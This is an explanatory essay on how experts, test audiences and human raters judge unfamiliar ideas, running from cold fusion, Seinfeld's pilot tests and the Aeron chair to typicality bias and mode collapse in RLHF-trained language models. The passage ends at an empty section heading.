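People who resist a new theory are sometimes right. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop cell. Many physicists scorned the claim because fusion on that scale should have given off a lethal amount of radiation. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment but found no reliable effect. For a while, however, each side had results that favoured it, and Curfs (1990) argues in *Experiment as Rhetoric in the Cold Fusion Controversy* that experimental results served as rhetoric in the dispute.

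Geologists in the 1920s reasonably doubted Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, proposed in 1912, although he is usually portrayed as a victim of closed minds. Trefil notes that Wegener had no workable account of what moved the continents and wrongly believed that their average height would increase over time. Geologists eventually accepted plate tectonics, a different theory that shares the idea of moving continents. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* describes the reception of Wegener's theory as contemptuous, except among some scientists, almost all from the Southern Hemisphere. That contempt is harder to defend than the doubts, because it gave younger geologists a reason not to look for better evidence.

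### The outsiders nobody lists

Science for the Public's *Resistance to New Ideas* is a typical collection of stories about scientists who faced hostility and turned out to be right. One of them is Lynn Margulis, who argued in the 1960s that complex cells arose when some microbes began to live inside others. Biologists now accept this explanation for mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In 1989, Fleischmann and Pons would have seemed to belong on such a list, since experts had attacked their startling claim too. People who compile these lists leave them out because they already know how each story ended. Margulis also proposed that the whip-like tails of some cells descend from spiral bacteria. Most biologists still reject that idea for lack of evidence, and people rarely mention it when they retell her story.

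A made-up example shows how these lists can mislead. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 startling theories, of which 10 are true and 990 are false, and experts resist 6 of the true ones and 940 of the false ones.

| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts resist | 6 | 940 | 0.6% |
| Experts take it seriously | 4 | 50 | 7.4% |

The experts' judgment is useful, since a theory they take seriously is about 12 times as likely to be true as one they resist. But they also resist six of the true theories, more than half, and a century later a writer can fill a chapter with those six. Readers who see only that chapter will think expert resistance is almost a reason to believe a theory.

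The studies of age and acceptance have a similar flaw. Nearly all of them concern theories that were eventually accepted, so scientists who accepted them late seem to have been slow to see the truth. In a study of cold fusion, being slow to accept the claim would be a sign of good judgement.

True theories that experts resisted and everyone then forgot are missing from the historical record, so nobody knows how many there have been. Historians also can't know whether proof that continents move would have come sooner if geologists in the 1920s had been more patient with the idea. It might not have, because the decisive measurements of the ocean floor needed instruments that nobody had yet.

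A fairer count would start with every surprising claim that a set of journals published in some past year and follow each one to the present. This would give historians a proper denominator for published theories, but it would still omit those that editors rejected and those whose authors gave up before submitting them.

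## Audience tests of unusual products and shows

Television networks and manufacturers also have stories of people misjudging something new. These stories are easier to check than those about scientists, because companies often measure reactions before a launch and ratings or sales afterwards. In the best-known stories, a test audience disliked an unusual show or product that later became a huge success.

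### Two comedies that tested badly

In 1989 NBC tested *The Seinfeld Chronicles*, a pilot (a sample episode that helps a network decide whether to order a series). It mixed Jerry Seinfeld's stand-up routines with rambling conversations about things like laundry and shirt buttons. According to Battaglio's *The Biz*, NBC usually tested pilots at the time by recruiting 400 households by telephone, showing them the pilot on an unused cable channel, and then calling to ask what they thought.

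NBC's researchers rated the *Seinfeld* pilot "weak", the lowest of three grades. They wrote in their memo that no part of the audience was eager to watch the show again. Viewers couldn't tell whether Jerry worked as a comedian in the story, found the jumps between routines and scenes disorienting, and didn't particularly like any of the supporting characters. One viewer complained, "You can't get too excited about going to the Laundromat." According to Den of Geek, adults and teenagers were lukewarm and children liked it even less.

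NBC left *Seinfeld* off its autumn schedule, but Rick Ludwin, the executive who had developed it, gave up a Bob Hope special to pay for four more episodes. The show returned in May 1990, took another three years to become a top-five hit, and has since earned about $4 billion.

Some of the viewers' complaints look like reactions to an unfamiliar format, and a few more episodes would have cleared up the confusion about Jerry's job. Other complaints were about weaknesses that the producers later fixed. For example, viewers wanted a better supporting cast, and the pilot lacked Elaine, who became one of the four main characters. The test results may have been fairly accurate about the pilot but a poor guide to the series.

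The pilot of *All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigoted dock worker, also consistently scored below average in tests at both ABC and CBS. The Television Academy's *All in the Family* attributes the low scores to how unconventional the show was. ABC turned the series down. CBS began broadcasting it in January 1971, and the first episode drew only 15% of the viewing audience, a distant third in its time slot. After good reviews, word of mouth and three Emmy awards, it became the most popular show on American television and stayed so for five years.

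The producer Norman Lear watched a CBS test of *All in the Family* through one-way glass. Viewers turned a dial to the right when they enjoyed something and to the left when it bored or offended them. In his memoir *Even This I Get to Experience*, Lear recalls that they howled with laughter while turning their dials to the left. He thought that nobody wanted to sit among strangers and approve of Archie's ethnic slurs. EBSCO's *All in the Family Confronts Controversial Issues (TV)* reports that some sociologists suspected the same of ABC's test audience.

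If Lear was right, viewers gave low scores because they were embarrassed, not because they disliked the unfamiliar. But a producer has an obvious reason to remember the test this way, and people can laugh at a joke and still honestly dislike the show.

### The Aeron chair

In 1994 the furniture company Herman Miller launched the Aeron, an office chair with a see-through mesh where other chairs had foam and fabric. Much of what people repeat about its testing comes from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* (2005). In Gladwell's account, early prototypes scored about 4.75 out of 10 for comfort, below the company's target of at least 7.5, but the score had risen above 8 by the launch. McCulloch's *Item #14* (2010), which draws on Gladwell and a design magazine, attributes the rise to longer trials. The first testers had the chair for only about half a day, and people who kept it longer found it more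 comfortable. But Herman Miller was also refining the prototypes during this period, so the rise can't be attributed to longer trials alone. The average score for looks never rose much above 6.

Accounts differ on how bad the first reactions were. McCulloch writes that test groups despised the chair, and according to Metropolis' *Aeron Chair*, focus groups spurned it. Don Chadwick, who designed it with Bill Stumpf, remembers only "mixed reactions". In *High risk, high reward*, Keith's interview with him for Herman Miller's website, he says that people were sceptical when they looked at the chair but changed their minds once they sat on it. His is the only first-hand account of the three, but he gave it decades later to the company that sells the chair. If it is accurate, the testers needed to try the chair more than they needed time to get used to it.

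The Aeron became the company's best-selling chair, and Herman Miller (2016) put total sales at over 7 million. According to notes on a Gladwell talk in Joho the Blog's *[PT] Malcolm Gladwell*, the groups that had called it ugly later called it beautiful. By then it was famous, so they may have been responding to its reputation as well as its familiarity. Some experts liked the chair from early on. The design magazine Icon reports that the Museum of Modern Art in New York had already judged it worthy of its permanent collection when it launched in Europe.

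The early critics may have been right about some things, despite the commercial success. Metropolis lists several complaints that experts still had 12 years later, including a knob that takes about 100 turns to go from the loosest setting to the tightest.

### Tests that were too kind

Coca-Cola changed the formula of its main drink in 1985 after taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. The tasters preferred the new version by 53% to 47%, according to The Branding Journal's *New Coke*. Customers were furious, and the company brought the old drink back within three months.

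With that many tasters, a 53–47 split reflects a real preference for the new drink. But 47% still preferred the old one, and a taste test can't measure how strongly people will feel about losing it. Coca-Cola accepts in its *History of Coca‑Cola* that the tests missed this attachment. Participants in the company's focus groups had shown it, but researchers dismissed the angry ones as a minority. Because the tasters didn't know which drink was which, the tests removed most of the familiar brand's advantage, which returned as soon as the new drink went on sale. A blind test can therefore overrate a new product by hiding that it is new.

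Audiences can also be too fond of novelty. Revenge of the Masked Scheduler (2016), a blog by a pseudonymous former scheduler at NBC and Fox, names science fiction and fantasy as the genres with the most false positives. Their pilots tend to score above the average for dramas because viewers like the idea, even though the characters get mediocre scores. Many of these shows depend on a secret and run out of story once they reveal it. A pilot also costs far more than an ordinary episode, so viewers may have liked special effects that later episodes would not have.

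People rarely retell stories of novel products that tested badly and then failed, but there are some. In the late 1980s the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds developed Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. Bryan Burrough and John Helyar describe in *Barbarians at the Gate* how few smokers in the company's tests liked the taste. The company tried selling it in a few American cities anyway, and withdrew it in 1989. (Other companies now sell heated tobacco successfully, so the idea was better than the product.)

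### Counting the flops

Tim Brooks, who ran programme research at NBC and later at the USA Network, thinks tests predict success fairly well. In *Getting It On*, Brooks (1983) writes that most pilots test poorly and that weak ones rarely succeed. In *Uses and Misuses of Program Research*, Brooks (1991) describes one network's study in which pilots with strong tests were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with moderate tests, which in turn succeeded more often than those with weak tests.

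Networks also seem to value audience testing, which a research executive would naturally defend. The WB network moved away from audience tests and then resumed them under a new president, according to TVWeek.

Tests can be useful even though many hits failed them, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a network broadcasts 100 pilots, of which 10 tested strongly, 30 moderately and 60 weakly, and the success rates for the three groups are 70%, 30% and 15%, respectively. The overall success rate is then 25%, about what Brooks gives for a typical season.

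| | Became a hit | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or moderate test | 16 | 24 |
| Weak test | 9 | 51 |

Nine of the 25 hits tested badly, but pilots with strong or moderate test results were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with weak results (40% versus 15%).

*Seinfeld* and *All in the Family* belong with the nine hits that tested badly. Like the lists of vindicated scientists, these cases alone can't give an error rate, because calculating one also requires the number of shows that tested badly and then failed.

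A real network can't fill in the bottom row, because it never broadcasts many of the pilots that test badly. Fox once tested *Them*, a drama about aliens living among humans, and it got one of the lowest scores of any drama pilot. Some executives liked it so much that they accused the researchers of fixing the results. Fox dropped it, so nobody knows whether viewers would have come to like it. The weak-testing pilots that do air often have a determined supporter like Ludwin, so they may do better than the rejected ones would have.

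Producers may also improve a show before it is broadcast. Test audiences for *Hill Street Blues*, an innovative police drama of the 1980s, said they wouldn't watch it, which Brooks calls a common reaction to radically different shows. But they liked some of the characters, and the producers made significant changes before the premiere. The pilot of *Mad About You* tested below average because viewers disliked a scene in which the newlywed couple had sex on a kitchen counter while their family was in the next room. Viewers liked the two leads, so NBC could fix the problem, and the show ran for seven seasons. The tests may have helped make these shows hits, though people count such shows as testing errors.

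To find out whether test audiences are biased against novelty, a network would need to compare test scores with later success, separately for unusual and ordinary shows. If audiences are too harsh on unusual shows, those that test badly should succeed more often than ordinary shows with the same scores. Neither Brooks nor the Masked Scheduler gives these figures. Brooks thinks viewers are wary of radically different shows, whereas the Masked Scheduler thinks they are too easily impressed by a clever premise.

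### A record that includes the rejects

Thomas Åstebro, an economist, found a better set of records at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Ontario, where experts graded inventions for members of the public for a fee. They rated each idea on 37 characteristics and then forecast its commercial prospects. Åstebro and the psychologist Derek Koehler reported in 2007 what became of 559 ideas, including those the experts had advised against. The experts ranked the ideas accurately by their chance of reaching the market, but their forecasts did not properly account for how few inventions get that far.

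Daniel Kahneman summarises this research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Of 411 projects with the lowest grades, only five reached the market and none succeeded. Some inventors surely gave up because of the grade, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling. But Kahneman reports that 47% of inventors carried on after being told that their project was hopeless. If that share applies to the 411, about 190 projects went ahead and none succeeded, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

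So these experts seldom rejected a good invention. But their record covers both ordinary and strange gadgets, so it can't show whether they judged the strange ones more harshly. It also doesn't offer much reassurance to an investor looking for a one-in-a-thousand breakthrough, because 411 rejected projects are too few to rule out misses that rare.

### How much of a hit is luck?

A test could measure exactly what people like and still predict hits badly, because people copy each other. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with an online music market. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with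 its own download counts starting at zero.

Downloads by people who could not see the download counts measured each song's appeal without social influence. When people could see the counts, the popular songs became even more popular, and different songs won in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for appeal had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five when people could see the counts.

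This weakens the usual lesson drawn from *All in the Family*. The people who tested the pilot had no reviews, Emmys or friends already watching to influence them. With a little less luck in the spring of 1971, CBS might have cancelled the show, and the low test scores would now look like good judgement. But in the music market, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so a very low score is still a useful warning.

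### Paintings that grow on people, and paintings that don't

People often like things more the more they see them, as Zajonc's theory of mere exposure predicts. James Cutting tested this in 2003 with 132 Impressionist paintings. He counted how often each one appeared in books at Cornell University's library, then showed adults the paintings in pairs. They tended to prefer the one that had appeared more often. Since publishers may choose better paintings, Cutting also showed students the less common ones repeatedly during a lecture course, for a few seconds at a time and without comment. By the end of the course, the students no longer preferred the frequently published paintings.

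All of Cutting's pictures were by accomplished painters. In 2013, Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran repeated the experiment with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American known for sentimental pictures of glowing cottages. The researchers considered these paintings bad art. Students who had seen them repeatedly in lectures liked them less than other students did. Repeated viewing did not clearly change students' liking for comparison pictures by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais.

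Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing helps people notice what is wrong with a bad painting. If the students had only been bored with seeing pictures again, they should have come to like Millais's paintings less as well as Kinkade's. But the study included more paintings by Kinkade than by Millais, so the students may have tired of Kinkade's style more than they noticed his faults.

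A low first rating can come from unfamiliarity or from a real flaw, and a second rating after more exposure helps distinguish the two. In a hypothetical trial, a strange chair scores 5 on the first day and 8 after two weeks, while a conventional one goes from 7 to 6. A company that looked only at first-day scores would choose the conventional chair, even though people rate the strange one higher after two weeks. The company needs to test both chairs for the full two weeks to see whether ratings rise for any chair people keep using.

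### Better tests

The blogger who took notes on Gladwell's talk objected that his examples mixed up different problems. Longer trials help when preferences change with experience, which probably explains part of what happened with the Aeron chair, but they don't help when viewers hide what they enjoy. A researcher could address that by letting people respond in private, and NBC's cable tests at least let them watch at home. New Coke's testers needed to tell people that the old drink would disappear.

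In 2003, Steve Hoeffler found that people were less sure how useful a really new product would be to them than how useful an improved version of a familiar one would be. This uncertainty makes their stated preferences less reliable, and they can't resolve it by trying a product that doesn't exist yet. Hoeffler asked them to imagine using the product in their own lives and reported that this improved the measurement of their preferences. The exercise is inexpensive, but people can only imagine uses that occur to them.

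In the 1990s, Glen Urban, Bruce Weinberg and John Hauser used a method called information acceleration to forecast demand for an electric car at General Motors. People visited a simulated showroom on a computer, read invented magazine articles and heard from actors playing other customers, as if electric cars were already established. They then said how likely they were to buy one. Urban and colleagues published validation tests in 1997 that were broadly encouraging, but they had few real sales figures to check their forecasts against. The method also depends on the researcher's guess about the future, since buyers who read favorable reviews in the simulation will want the car more.

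*Malcolm Gladwell on the instability of preference* (Udell, 2004) reports Gladwell's claim that asking people to explain their preferences pushes them towards whatever is familiar and easy to explain. A 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues gives this some support. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who first had to give reasons for liking or disliking the posters more often took a humorous one instead of an art print, and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Brooks, however, wants viewers to put their reasons into words, because producers can't fix a show without knowing what people disliked about it. A researcher can address both concerns by recording the rating before asking for the reasons.

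## Human ratings used to train AI systems

NBC's audience tests could determine what happened to a pilot that already existed, whereas AI developers use ratings to change what a system will produce. A slight preference for the familiar among raters could therefore affect every later answer.

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large collection of text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Developers then train a reward model, here on people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips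 the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

Models usually give less varied answers after this training, a change known as mode collapse. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The version Meta trained to follow instructions answered 7 most of the time. The base model also favoured 7, but only slightly.

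### A bonus for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of this narrowing on the raters. (ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published *Verbalized Sampling* in 2026.) They propose that people have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer the more conventional of two equally good texts. They draw on the theories of mere exposure, processing fluency and schema congruity, though Mandler also thought that people enjoy small surprises. In their model, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns the reward

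$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model would write it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is zero for a completely predictable answer and becomes more negative as the answer gets less predictable. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters therefore deduct more from less predictable answers.

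To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of AI answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether the more predictable answer had the higher helpfulness score. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 when they measured predictability with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so chance is very unlikely to explain the results. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score.

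Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.57. Output A has a utility of 3.0 and a log-likelihood of −1.5 per token, and output B has a utility of 3.5 and a log-likelihood of −2.5. Their rewards are

$$A: 3.0 - 0.57 \times 1.5 = 2.145, \qquad B: 3.5 - 0.57 \times 2.5 = 2.075.$$

Raters choose A slightly more often, although B is better. Reward models usually assume that a rater chooses A over B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, which is about 52% here. Without the bias against novelty, raters would choose B about 62% of the time.

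The example uses a large gap in predictability. The published results imply that the gap in the HelpSteer pairs had a standard deviation of only about 0.6. A gap of that size would take about 0.35 points off the less predictable answer, and B would still win. The bias would therefore usually change the outcome only when the two answers were otherwise fairly close.

### From a small bonus to a narrow model

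In the last stage of training, developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise that movement. This problem has a known solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting the reward with the typicality term gives

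$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

because $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$ is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise term drops out because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model tells the first twice as often as the second. With no bias, the exponent is 1 and the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.57, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 4 to 1. If $\beta$ is only 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the ratio is about 100 to 1. Raters who only slightly prefer typical jokes could produce a model that almost always tells the same one.

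However, this calculation mixes two units. The exponent applies to the probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-likelihood per token. Averaging divides an answer's log-likelihood by its length $L$, so for answers of equal length the exponent should be $1 + \alpha/(\beta L)$. For answers of 100 tokens, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.57, the exponent is 1.01, which barely changes a 2-to-1 preference.

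The measured bias could still matter. With these values, if one answer's tokens are on average a standard deviation more predictable than another's, training would multiply the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 1.8. This effect is much weaker than doubling the exponent, and the HelpSteer estimates don't show that typicality bias alone is strong enough to cause severe mode collapse.

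### Is the preference a mistake?

Two equally correct answers can still differ in value, because one may be clearer, better organised or more complete. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a stricter test could match the pairs on those too. Length may also matter, since a base model usually predicts later tokens better with more context, and raters often like longer answers.

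The full HelpSteer data hint at this problem. When Zhang and colleagues included all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, $\alpha$ fell only slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49. But the published odds ratios imply that paired answers differed more than twice as much in predictability when their correctness scores were unequal as when they were equal. This would happen if better answers tend to be more predictable, in which case some of the apparent bias could come from raters rewarding quality that the correctness score missed.

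Conventional wording can be a merit. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to examine phrases in short passages of fiction. In passages by two open AI models, phrases with rarer combinations of words were less likely to make sense in context, but the researchers found no such relationship in human fiction from *The New Yorker*. One GPT-5 phrase, which described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", did not work in context. A rater who marks down improbable text from an AI model will therefore often be right.

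The same study suggests that not everyone dislikes novelty. Across 8,618 judgements, when the writers called a phrase novel, they almost always thought it made sense too. On a separate set of texts, expert writers also tended to prefer those that an AI model rated as more novel. Experts in fiction may want something different from the people who rate a chatbot's answers to everyday questions.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in four more collections of comparisons by checking how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood. They report rates 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, but their chart also shows smaller gaps. For a set of summaries that people had compared, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 56.4%, depending on the base model. With 2,500 pairs, the lowest rate is compatible with no bias. UltraFeedback, one of the collections with a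 clearer effect, contains judgements by GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about human taste. Zhang and colleagues did not match the answers on correctness in any of these four checks.

A reward model may also score familiar text higher than its raters would. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models' scores for individual words with how common the words are in English. For a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words, but only two still did so after adjustment for how positive the words were. For a prompt about the "worst" thing, eight of the ten still did so after this adjustment. The paper suggests that this bias may come from the base model that developers turn into the reward model. If so, hiring raters who like novelty would remove only part of the bias.

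### Narrowing without raters

Models lose much of their variety before they are trained on comparisons between answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, an open family of models, at different stages of training. On their scale, 100% would mean that the poems had nothing in common. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 10.8% after DPO, the stage that uses comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the loss.

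In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found the same for Olmo 3, another open model family, on 15 tasks. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning and DPO removed another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the corresponding losses were 38% and 23%. An AI model had judged some of the comparisons used for DPO, so the DPO losses were not due to human taste alone.

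Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On simple programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the loss to reduced variety among correct answers, and the rest to the disappearance of wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, however, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. Both versions of Olmo wrote stories that were far more alike than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

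Supervised fine-tuning makes a model's output less varied if the fine-tuning examples are less varied than the text the base model learned from. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that this loss of variety grew with the number of examples and was greater in larger models, which fit the examples more closely.

Training on more human examples can also make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on people's answers to three large surveys and measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before training, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents' answers did. With enough survey data, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming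 tasks, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and training moved both towards the human level.

The two results are consistent because in both studies the models became about as varied as the material they learned from, so mode collapse is not inevitable. But collecting more comparisons from the same raters won't remove their typicality bias, since a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also reproduce their bias.

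The training objective can also cause collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system trained only to maximise its average reward does best by producing only the highest-scoring output. The penalty for straying from the original model weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.05, for example, a real advantage of 0.5 in utility multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by about 22,000. The paper recommends dividing each reward by the output's current probability, so that the system learns to produce outputs in proportion to their reward.

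Nobody yet seems to have trained the same model twice, once on ordinary ratings and once on ratings corrected for typicality. Such a comparison would show how much of the collapse comes from raters. For now, typicality bias looks like a plausible contributor, but probably not the main cause.

### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A collapsed model tends to give its most typical response to any request. If asked for one joke, it may give the one about the coffee that filed a police report because it "got mugged". If asked for a list with probabilities, its most typical response is a varied set of jokes, which can resemble the distribution the model learned from its original training text.

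*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. When researchers asked models to choose among equally likely options, more than 94% of the calls produced the same option, even though the models could describe the right distribution.

Zhang and colleagues compared the new prompt with ordinary prompts and with a simple request for five items. They used a computer model to measure diversity as how much the texts differed in meaning, and the table gives the average as a percentage.

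| Task | One at a time | Five at a time | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, most of the improvement came from asking for five items, and for jokes nearly all of it did. When people rated the variety of the outputs instead, the results differed for poems and stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, stories averaged 2.74 with ordinary prompts, 2.76 with a list and 3.06 with probabilities. So the probabilities seem to add variety that readers notice, though not much for jokes.

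Users can also get stranger responses by asking for ones with a probability below some threshold, such as 1%. Smaller models sometimes write worse when they have to produce several responses and estimate their probabilities at the same time.

After DPO, verbalized sampling restored the diversity of Tulu's poems to about two thirds of the base model's level, compared with 24% for ordinary prompts. Springer and colleagues likewise found that asking for several stories at once helped but did not close the gap. Karouzos and colleagues go further, concluding that nobody can fix the problem after training. Their evidence for this is weaker because they tested switching off the model's reasoning, not asking for a list.

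Developers can instead try to keep the variety during training. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One favours varied answers among those that people prefer. The other lets developers record that two answers are about equally good, so that the model doesn't learn to suppress one for an arbitrary reason. Recording ties seems especially useful against typicality bias, which is most harmful when answers are nearly equal in value.

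Springer and colleagues label each training document with a short description of its subject and other features. The model learns to write a description and then a matching text. During fine-tuning, it learns from the example answers but not from their descriptions, so it keeps the wide range of subjects it learned earlier. Models trained this way lost as little as one-sixth as much diversity as models with standard fine-tuning.

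In a test of another method, *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three students with technical backgrounds compared sets of five outputs. In 70.3% of comparisons, they judged the new model's set more creative than the standard model's. Showing people whole sets may be as important as the training method. A rater who sees only one story about an old bear in the morning mist cannot know that the model nearly always writes that story. All of these remedies are meant to produce variety within a model's existing range, and none of the results shows that a model produced something unprecedented.

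### Ratings with no preference behind them

A rater with typicality bias still has a preference, even if a distorted one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings express no stable preference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings.) They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

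One person in PRISM, a large collection of chatbot ratings, rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated two almost identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, about a fifth. The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical exchanges and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. Those 44 cases can't show how common such ratings are, because they were selected for being inconsistent.

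In a second collection, people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, so Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is more than random noise. But the scale may explain part of this difference, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

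These findings matter for unprecedented artifacts because people have no settled opinion of something they have never seen. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to form judgements of novel cases on the spot, based on whatever happens to catch their attention. If raters answer more or less at random, their ratings will contain little information but no consistent bias against novelty. If they rely on what looks familiar, averaging won't remove the resulting bias. Developers could distinguish between these cases by showing raters some items twice and letting them answer that they don't know.

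### Raters who fall behind

Nobody appears to have measured whether typicality bias would hold back an open-ended system, whose outputs must keep being both new to an observer and learnable. The answer has to be inferred by replacing the base model in Zhang and colleagues' formula with the rater's own expectations. A rater then deducts more from an artifact the less the rater could have predicted it.

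Under the definition's novelty condition, a rater who has stopped learning will find new artifacts increasingly hard to predict. Sheth and colleagues express this as a falling probability, so the familiarity term would become more negative as the system advanced.

Suppose each generation of artifacts is worth 0.3 more than the one before, while its log-likelihood for a particular rater falls by 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.57, the rater's score changes by $0.3 - 0.57 = -0.27$ per generation. After ten generations, the artifacts are worth 3 points more, but the rater scores them 2.7 points lower. If the rater studies the artifacts closely enough to limit the fall in log-likelihood to 0.4 per generation, the score rises by about 0.07 per generation. In this example, better artifacts get higher scores only if the log-likelihood falls by less than about 0.53 per generation.

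This inference could fail if the penalty levels off. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from ordinary chatbot answers, and raters may not distinguish very strange artifacts from even stranger ones. The definition also allows the penalty to level off, because artifacts can keep getting harder to predict by smaller and smaller amounts. The inference could also fail if a person only chooses among the current options, as Picbreeder's visitors did, because a penalty that applied equally to all of them would not affect the choice. The bias would matter only if some options were more familiar than others, and it would then slow the system's move away from familiar artifacts.

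*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers repeatedly fitted a statistical model to its own output, keeping only samples that passed a check against a limited set of reference data. Types of data that were rare or far from the reference became rarer. When each new batch replaced the old one, the rare type disappeared completely in two of three conditions and almost completely in the third. The loss was smaller when the researchers also kept the old data. Unlike a human rater, who can learn, the check was a fixed rule.

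Hughes and colleagues raise a more basic problem than bias, which is that people must understand at least part of an artifact's significance before they can give informed guidance about it. If artifacts become too complex for that, the system may be unsafe, and it stops being open-ended for those people because they can no longer learn from it. They suggest designing systems that teach their observers as they run and point out unexpected and possibly important artifacts. Sheth and colleagues add that guidance that worked at an early stage may stop working later, so people would have to keep revising it.

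Explaining an artifact to raters could reduce both problems by making it more predictable and easier to judge. But a persuasive explanation could also raise the score of a bad artifact. And it may be rational for raters to give a low score to an artifact they can't understand, especially if it could do harm.

To test the inference, researchers could run an open-ended system for a long time and show its latest artifacts to two groups of raters, one that has followed the system from the beginning and one that is seeing its work for the first time. If unfamiliarity lowers scores, the newcomers should rate the artifacts lower. In Go, researchers could also play the strategies against each other to see which group judged them more accurately.

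## AI outputs that people judged before the outcome was known

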